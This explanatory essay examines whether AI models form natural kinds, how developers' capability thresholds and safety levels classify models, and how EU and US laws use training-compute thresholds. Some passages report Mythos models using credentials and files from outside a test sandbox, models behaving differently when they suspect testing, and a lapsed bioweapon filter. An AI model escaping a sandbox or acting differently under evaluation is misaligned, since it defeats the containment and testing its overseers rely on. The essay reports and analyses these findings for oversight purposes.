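The proposal is less convincing because its numbers don't match its argument. Reynolds's example weights give 7% to storing memories and 6% to speed, so swapping a model's scores of 90% for memory and 0% for speed would lower its total by less than one point. The measure of $p$ has a similar problem. Reynolds calculates it by correlating a model's ten scores before and after the disturbance and converting the correlation $r$ to $(1+r)/2$. If the disturbance completely scrambles the model's strengths and weaknesses, $r$ will be around 0 and $p$ around 0.5. But Reynolds describes 0.5 as only halfway to random, and counts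 a pattern as having collapsed only below that value.

Memory across sessions is a bigger problem. A model whose parameters stay fixed after release retains nothing between sessions unless it has notes or another external store, so its $d$ is close to 0. Reynolds replaces a zero with one millionth, so a model that scores 0.9 on the other two measures gets an index of about 0.01. Nearly all such models would get tiny values, however much they differed in other ways.

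A model with fixed parameters, run in the same set-up, is also exactly the same from one day to the next, whereas Reynolds imagines a reasoning score that falls from 70% to 30% after a day. Reynolds predicts that models with poor retention will lose more reasoning ability over 72 hours than models with good retention. Fixed models should lose none, which would count against the theory by Reynolds's own criterion. The theory fits a person, or an AI that keeps learning, much better than a model with fixed parameters.

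One of Reynolds's proposed experiments could still be valuable. It would weaken one ability at a time and measure the effect on the others. If damage to reasoning also worsened performance in mathematics and planning, that would be evidence of a causal link, which correlations between scores can't provide. The paper contains no such results, and its figures are illustrative. It also assesses each model separately, so it could at most show that many models share in one kind, general intelligence, to different degrees, and not that Claude or Gemini is a kind.

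### Kinds of system by function

Philosophers who deny that man-made things form real kinds often point out that a thing's function doesn't determine what it is made of. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) similarly denies that chairs and houses are natural kinds in the narrow sense, which depends on common inner properties. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) instead starts from function to defend real kinds of AI.

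On this account, two AI systems belong to the same kind if they have the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data. A more detailed description of the function gives a narrower kind. Within a kind, two systems count as identical if they are subject to the same commitments, such as accuracy above 90%, and meet them to the same level. Ferrario groups these commitments under trustworthiness.

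Suppose two hospitals buy copies of a program that finds small fractures in X-rays. One hospital retrains its copy carefully, while the other retrains its copy rarely and on poor data. After a while the copies perform differently, and Ferrario concludes that they are no longer the same system, even if a surgeon tells patients that they are. A safety test of one copy would then be weak evidence about the other.

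A shared function supports few predictions, though. In another of Ferrario's examples, two parcel-sorting machines run on different models but count as identical because they do the job equally well overall. Someone who knew how one machine fails could not infer how the other does. Most general-purpose language models also have much the same broad function, so this theory would put Claude, Gemini and GPT in one kind. Strictly, the theory applies only to the systems built on these models, because Ferrario treats a trained model as part of an AI system.

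The levels also depend on chosen cut-offs. Ferrario's simplest example assigns level 1 to accuracy of at least 90%, level 0.5 to accuracy from 70% up to 90%, and level 0 to anything lower. A fall from 90.1% to 89.9% then ends a system's existence, while a fall from 89% to 71% does not. Ferrario replies that a society can define the levels so that small changes rarely matter, but a small change that crosses a cut-off will always matter.

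Ferrario has a good reason for requiring equal levels instead of similar ones. If scores within three points counted as the same level, systems at 90% and 88% would match, as would systems at 88% and 86%, but systems at 90% and 86% would not. Similarity along a continuum can't by itself divide things into separate classes. Someone has to choose cutoffs, or the classes have to be based on something other than the scores.

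The theory is also unclear about repairs. Ferrario describes a fitness app that deteriorates and then returns to its original level after a major overhaul, and concludes that the repaired app is a new system. But Ferrario's criterion compares only two moments, and the app has the same function, commitments and level at both. By that criterion, the repaired app is the same system as the original.

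### Shared causes and separate changes

The case for natural kinds among AI models is strongest where we know of a common cause for the models' similarities, such as copied parameters or broad training. Kinds can have fuzzy boundaries, as species do. A merged model that is hard to classify is better called a hybrid than treated as evidence that the two lineages it came from aren't kinds.

The main argument against treating a group of models as a natural kind is that developers can often change one property without changing the rest. For example, they can train a model to refuse more requests without making it worse at algebra. A human body that gets too hot sweats until its temperature returns to normal, but no similar process restores a changed property in a family of models. Developers also alter their models with every release, whereas people rarely redesign an animal between generations.

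This freedom has limits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so the two may be hard to change separately. Training copies of one base model, each to change a single behavior, would show which other properties change with it. Properties that kept changing together would be good evidence for a cluster. If most changed independently, we could infer little from a model's family name beyond its history.

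Such clusters could exist even if scores form a continuum. Suppose hobbyists fine-tune three models from each of two base models, with these invented results.

| Model | Coding score | Base model | Does an attack on base X also work on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | X | Yes |
| 2 | 45 | Y | No |
| 3 | 50 | X | Yes |
| 4 | 54 | Y | No |
| 5 | 59 | X | Yes |
| 6 | 63 | Y | No |

The coding scores are almost evenly spaced, so a test for clusters would find none. The models still fall into two groups by descent, which predicts the weakness perfectly. If further training removed the weakness from model 5, the pattern would have an exception, but descent would still predict the weakness much better than the coding score does. Someone who discovered the attack on model 1 and relied only on the scores would warn the owner of model 2, which is safe, before the owner of model 3.

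## What do the developers' safety levels classify?

Several AI developers have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities without waiting for evidence that models form natural classes. They promise certain safeguards for models above a threshold, and a safety level is the class that the threshold creates. Such levels can be useful even if models form a continuum. Developers set a separate threshold for each kind of danger, and they can apply different safeguards to the same model. The levels therefore classify combinations of a capability and its safeguards, one danger at a time, rather than rank whole models.

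### From a threat to a safeguard

A safety level starts from a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI model to severe harm. For example, a developer might worry that someone with a biology degree could use a model to make and spread a known pathogen. The developer sets the capability threshold at the amount of help from a model that would make this realistic. Testers then look for signs that a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must apply the corresponding safeguards, such as filters on biology questions and better protection of the model's parameters against theft.

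*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, all twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eight state conditions for halting development. The survey also describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of biology questions.

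These tests measure the threshold only indirectly, because testers can't let novices try to build a weapon. Testers instead measure skills that are safer to test, and the developer has to judge what the results mean for the real threat.

### Where three developers draw their lines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still in force in November, has four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers novel ones. The third covers heavily used AI systems that people rely on and that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research.

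OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines two levels, High and Critical, in each. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented pathways. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models that reach High before they are released. For models that reach Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

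Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause a given severe harm. *Common Elements* quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, where the levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Google DeepMind may have revised them since.

All three developers have thresholds for biological weapons, but the details differ.

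| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps with | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon and using it | No baseline given |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
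| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Creating a known threat | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or fully automated production | No baseline given |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Causing additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

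The last column matters because most of these thresholds concern how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Suppose a team completes a difficult step 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% of the time with the best AI of 2023, and 30% of the time with a new model. The new model adds 25 points over the 2021 baseline but only 15 over the 2023 baseline. It could therefore cross one developer's threshold and not another's, even if both developers agreed on every test result.

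The developers also list different dangers. Anthropic's four thresholds don't include one for cyberattacks, although the company filters dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI assigned its highest level for cybersecurity before it did so for any other danger.

### What remains of the AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. At biosafety level 1, researchers work with microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed suits or cabinets. The idea was that more dangerous models would likewise need stricter containment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

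A biosafety level describes a laboratory's precautions, not the microbe. A laboratory can test blood samples for HIV at level 2, but one that grows large quantities of the virus needs level 3. Anthropic's first policy blurred this distinction by using "ASL" for both models and their safeguards. In October 2024, version 2.0 restricted the term to safeguards, so that Anthropic could match them to particular capabilities "rather than broad model categories."

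In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below, explaining that "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." A model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate research, so it would make little sense to wait for it to reach a whole new level.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed the policy much more. Anthropic kept capability thresholds, the executive responsible for it, and the name "ASL-3" for a set of protections already in use. It stopped listing the controls that future levels would require because it had found such lists too rigid. Instead, a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is under control. Anthropic also added public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

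The main loss was Anthropic's unilateral promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

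Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic is about to have a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it promises to wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to vetted people and organizations. Any classification by capability has to put the two in the same class, even though what an unvetted person can do with each is very different.

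The model also has several separate assessments rather than one overall level, and there is no rule for combining them. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, which puts it above the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic places it below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty." The company also considers the model much less capable than its own researchers and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

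The successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers it if it concerns biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The customer is therefore using a system of several models. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, so the drop may reflect fewer false alarms rather than weaker protection.

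Safeguards can also fail while a model stays the same. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's filters that lasted eleven months before the company noticed. The Next Web covered the failure under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. During that time, the ASL-3 label did not mean that filters covered every conversation.

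These levels depend more on a model's capabilities than on its tendencies. Even Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to any system that could plausibly carry out sabotage if directed to, whether or not it tends to. The developer uses evidence about tendencies later, when arguing that a model above the threshold is safe enough to use.

A model can become more capable while misbehaving less. Help Net Security reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. A level based on capability alone would not reflect most of that improvement in behavior.

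### How Astra became Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI took several weeks to classify GPT-6 Astra.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It based this judgment on internal evaluations from the preceding days and on expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that Astra did meet it. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

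OpenAI attributes the final decision to more evidence and additional evaluations. The label may therefore have changed because OpenAI knew more about Astra, even if Astra itself stayed the same. Failing to identify a Critical model is also worse than wrongly treating a model as Critical, so a developer may want to treat a possible Critical model as Critical before it is sure. A scheme with one threshold then needs three categories: below, above, and too uncertain to treat as below.

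A developer can still release a model rated at the highest level. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers with a Critical rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. OpenAI says its researchers used the new model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. This count comes from the developer, but it is closer to what the definition of Critical describes than a score on a set of exercises would be.

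### What ten attempts can show

A small number of attempts at a complete attack leaves a wide range of possible success rates, even though repeating such a test seems like a good way to place a model. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. We can calculate which true success rates are compatible with each result.

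Suppose the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$. The lower end of an exact 95% interval for three successes is the value of $p$ at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025.$$

The solution is about 0.07. The upper end is about 0.65, the value at which three or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

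| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

If a developer set a threshold at a 50% success rate, neither version of Mythos Preview could be confidently placed above or below it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about one in six series of ten attempts, and six times or more in over a third of them. Classifying such a model by a single series could therefore easily give a different result if the series were repeated.

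More attempts help if the model's true success rate isn't too close to 50%. With 120 successes in 200 attempts, the interval would run from about 53% to 67%, all above 50%. But if the true rate were 51%, an evaluator would need nearly 20,000 attempts for an 80% chance of showing that it was above 50%. A long attack on a simulated network costs too much to repeat that often.

These intervals account only for chance variation. A better harness could raise the true rate, and the result could be misleading if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

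Tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company is less sure of its low rating for the risk from automated research because its best tests no longer distinguish between strong models. A developer then has to rely on expert opinion, staff experience and trends, which leave more room for judgement.

### Thresholds that move

A model can also change class when a developer rewrites the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to two of the company's thresholds, for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

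The Next Web reports that a model used to cross the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" people trying to develop them. Under the new wording, it must be able to replace experts who are hard to find. Anthropic concedes that its models may significantly help such people, but places the models below the new threshold, though they might have been above the old one.

Anthropic made this change in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern." There is a reasonable case for it, since almost any good reference tool significantly helps a weapons team, and whether the team would still need to recruit a rare specialist is a more definite test. But the new threshold is also higher, and outsiders can't tell from such a brief explanation whether Anthropic had learned more about the threat or its models had come too close to the old threshold. This would have been easier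 to judge if Anthropic had published a verdict under both wordings.

The reason for the other change is more specific. The threshold for automated research is meant to mark the point at which AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. While discussing it, Anthropic's staff asked whether the threshold would be met if the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed, but would have been much slower without AI tools. In July they decided that it would not.

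For example, suppose progress on some index never exceeded 15 points a year in the past, and would now have fallen to 5 without AI tools but is still 15 with them. The tools have tripled the pace, but the trend has not accelerated, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. Anthropic also says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

Earlier revisions added some criteria and removed others. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the levels of ability it originally had in mind didn't require them. In 2025, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. OpenAI later moved persuasion out of its framework and reduced its levels to High and Critical, so the "medium" level that *Common Elements* records o1-preview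 as reaching no longer exists.

### A threshold with no model above it

Anthropic's research threshold may not classify models at all. One way to meet it is with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automated research is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely.

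A doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, with a factor of 3 from more computing and another factor of 3 from better algorithms. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, so a year at double the pace would have to do the same.

In November 2026, Anthropic reached two verdicts within two days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the documents. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, though with uncertainty. A share filing on 10 November said that Anthropic had met it, based on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. (Zinner's newsletter credits a bot as co-author, but it quotes and links to the filings.)

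The two statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other is about a company's rate of progress. However, the policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross this threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold on the basis of an expectation, it isn't obvious which model, if any, counts as highly capable. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

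The estimates of past acceleration were also close to the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, as Zinner reports. In the policy's example, that would multiply effective computing power by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold. Measurements can hardly be precise enough for that difference to be meaningful. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations thought it probably had not.

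A threshold that required clear measurements might trigger safeguards too late, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it is done. A forecast avoids this delay, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's because the company has not disclosed which models it expects or how much faster they would make its work.

### Promises that their authors can change

The best argument for safety levels is that a developer decides which risks are acceptable before it knows how inconvenient that decision will be. A company with a finished model and impatient customers has a strong incentive to find the model's risks acceptable. A threshold the company published a year earlier makes this harder to do. Staff also have a deadline to work to, and critics can quote the threshold.

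There is some evidence that these policies lead companies to build safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that its ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible, that the company activated them in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. A public goal can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays for such discoveries. But Anthropic judged its own success in both cases, and it might have built some of these safeguards without a policy.

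Advance commitments are also less complete than they look. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had defined the Critical thresholds but not yet specified its responses to them. The framework required safeguards during development but didn't give the details. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework by 18 August, before it formally classified Astra. By mid-November, OpenAI had apparently not published a new version. However, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a new practice of reviewing models and safeguards together before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

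Critics mainly complain that developers can abandon a promise when it starts to matter. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it also excluded more company insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand. In 2026 it gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists this among his reasons for asking what sort of company Anthropic is. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by citing costly steps it had taken, including strict biology filters and a delay to Mythos.

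Anthropic defends the changes themselves by arguing that a rule written in ignorance can be a bad rule. It excluded the insiders because it was concerned about many people misusing a model through a jailbreak, not a few employees stealing it. This is a fair reason to revise a safeguard, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about the pause, because a promise to stop is meant for situations in which stopping requires a sacrifice. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices, but they don't show that it would pause.

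The other complaint is that developers judge their own models. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk reports are adequate, and an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards its models need. A laboratory, by contrast, doesn't write the biosafety rules it works under. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold for novel weapons but rejects Anthropic's verdict on automated research, and thinks such verdicts rest largely on impressions.

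Outside review is the usual reply, and it has had some effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, and METR's later figure of 1.97 was more precise than the public report. But reviewers can't publish everything they see. In August, The Next Web noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had gained the power to demand an outside review and had not used it.

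Common thresholds would limit each developer's freedom to set its own. OpenAI has proposed them, and would require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It suggests perplexity, possibly combined with other tests, as the closest equivalent to an IQ score for models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

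Unlike the existing schemes, that proposal would classify whole models by one general level. It would be simpler to administer, but two models with the same perplexity can differ in their skill at cyberattacks. Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it and on how each model splits that text into tokens, so developers would have to agree on both for a shared threshold to be comparable. OpenAI accepts that no measure of intelligence guarantees control, and proposes that developers first show they can monitor a model's behavior well enough.

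## What do legal thresholds classify?

A developer can adjust its safety levels to its own models, but a law has to apply the same threshold to every developer. The main laws on advanced AI base this threshold on training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Legislators use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Some of these laws also use the developer's revenue, so they classify companies as well as models.

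### The lines in the law

The European Union's AI Act defines a class of general-purpose models and, within it, a class with "systemic risk." The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Systemic risk, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

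Three US state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (as amended) and Illinois's SB 315, combine a threshold for training compute with a criterion about the developer. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and imposes further duties if the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The RAISE Act uses the same two figures.

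| Class | Quantity and line | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, and generates language | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP (a presumption) | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
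| California, frontier developer | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| California, large frontier developer | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, large frontier developer | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | 1 January 2027 |

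The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for systemic-risk models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to a model, fine its provider (the company that puts the model on the market) up to 3% of global turnover, or ask for the model's withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission's AI Office says it will try technical discussions with providers first.

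A provider can contest the classification of a model that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses this threshold or the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that such arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. A provider with excellent filters but a very capable model would therefore probably fail.

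The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, sometimes after an alert from a panel of scientists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the energy used in training, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with 10,000 registered business users counts as having wide reach. A provider with new reasons can ask for a designated model to be reassessed after six months.

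One model can thus be in the EU's class because of its training compute, another because of its test results and a third partly because of its customers. Models in the class share a legal status but need not share any of these properties. Someone who knows only that a model has "systemic risk" in the legal sense therefore knows what its provider must do, but not which of the properties the model has.

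The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever somebody builds a better one. But the compute threshold of 10²⁵ stays the same until the Commission amends it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about four times that much compute, so the law still presumes that it matches the most advanced models, although later models are far more capable.

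### Why legislators count operations

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers know early how much compute they will use. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its articles, state that training takes a lot of planning and that developers allocate computing resources in advance, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, estimates that a developer can be fairly sure it will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins, when there is no model to test yet.

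If a duty has to start early, developers need to know early that it applies. A rule on how to choose training data is useless if a developer learns only after choosing the data that the rule applies. Bommasani and colleagues make this point about thresholds based on test results, which are available only after training, and thresholds based on a model's effects on society, which appear only after release.

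Compute is also fairly easy to calculate. For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to adjust its parameters. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is roughly

$$C = 6ND.$$

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues did a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts and got 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, $N$ counts only the active ones.

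The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the training time. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If they ran at 40% of that speed for 70 days, which is a realistic assumption, they performed about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and crossed the EU's line after 18 days. Erben and colleagues recommend this method for regulators because it doesn't require developers to reveal how they designed the model, and companies that rent out chips could help check the figures.

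Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could stay under a benchmark threshold by training the model to do badly on the test, but cutting training compute usually makes the model weaker. A compute threshold also exempts most small companies, because they can't afford training runs large enough to reach it.

### What counts as an operation

Operation counts can still be disputed. When outsiders have to guess some of the details, the two methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of up to two. One method could put a model at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below a threshold of 10²⁵, while the other puts it at 1.4 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. An error of that size would not change the classification of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

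Disagreement about which operations to count is harder to resolve. Many developers train their models partly on text that other models have written. The AI Act's recitals list generating such text among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues would mostly exclude the operations used to generate it, since they don't directly change the new model's parameters and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a text. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, also proposes excluding them, because developers discard much of the text they generate.

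Combined models raise a similar question. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and joins them into one. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest single figure, 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. They reason that joining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, though they know of no evidence that anyone has.

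The lobby submission objects to a plan to count the compute used for later modifications together with the compute used to train the original model. If a small company used 2 × 10²³ FLOP to modify another company's base model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model would cross the threshold, even if the changes made it safer. The small company would then have the duties of a systemic-risk provider, so it might prefer to leave a flaw unfixed. The objection comes from an interested party, but any rule that adds up compute will produce such cases near its threshold.

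### How much compute reveals about a model

Training compute predicts general capability better than it predicts any particular skill. Erben and colleagues show data for 231 language models in which larger training runs were clearly associated with better next-token prediction. Compute is less strongly associated with average performance across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on a single task.

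Every step from compute to risk loses some information. Suppose compute correlates at 0.8 with general capability, and general capability correlates at 0.8 with skill at cyberattacks. If compute affects that skill only through general capability, compute and the skill correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so compute explains about 41% of the variation in the skill. The correlation between general capability and a dangerous skill can be stronger than 0.8, as Ren and colleagues found for knowledge useful for biological weapons.

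Compute is a much weaker indicator of how a model behaves than of its capability, since models of nearly equal capability can differ greatly in restraint. Bommasani and colleagues add that compute does not reflect how a company releases its model or who uses it.

A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is more capable. After the main training run, developers can improve a model with a modest amount of extra training compute. They can also let it use more compute when it answers, which doesn't change its training compute.

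Training compute still helps identify the strongest models. Between 2018 and 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold each year. Developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models rather than to match existing ones with less compute, so the leading models still tend to need very large training runs. Compute is less useful for identifying models that reach the same capability a year or two later, because by then developers have learned to get there with less of it.

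### The same line, two years later

Developers keep finding ways to train more efficiently, so the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, a capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when legislators set the line needs

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24}$$

two years later. A model with that capability is then well below the line, even though it can do as much harm as before.

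The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their 95% interval is 5 to 14 months.

| Rate of improvement | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP |
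|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Falls threefold a year | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Halves every 5 months | 3.6 × 10²³ |

At the fastest estimated rate of efficiency improvement, reaching the capability takes less than four times the 10²³ FLOP at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. At the slowest rate, the compute needed is within a factor of about three of the systemic-risk threshold. These estimates are based on how well models predict text, and efficiency in a particular skill could improve faster or slower.

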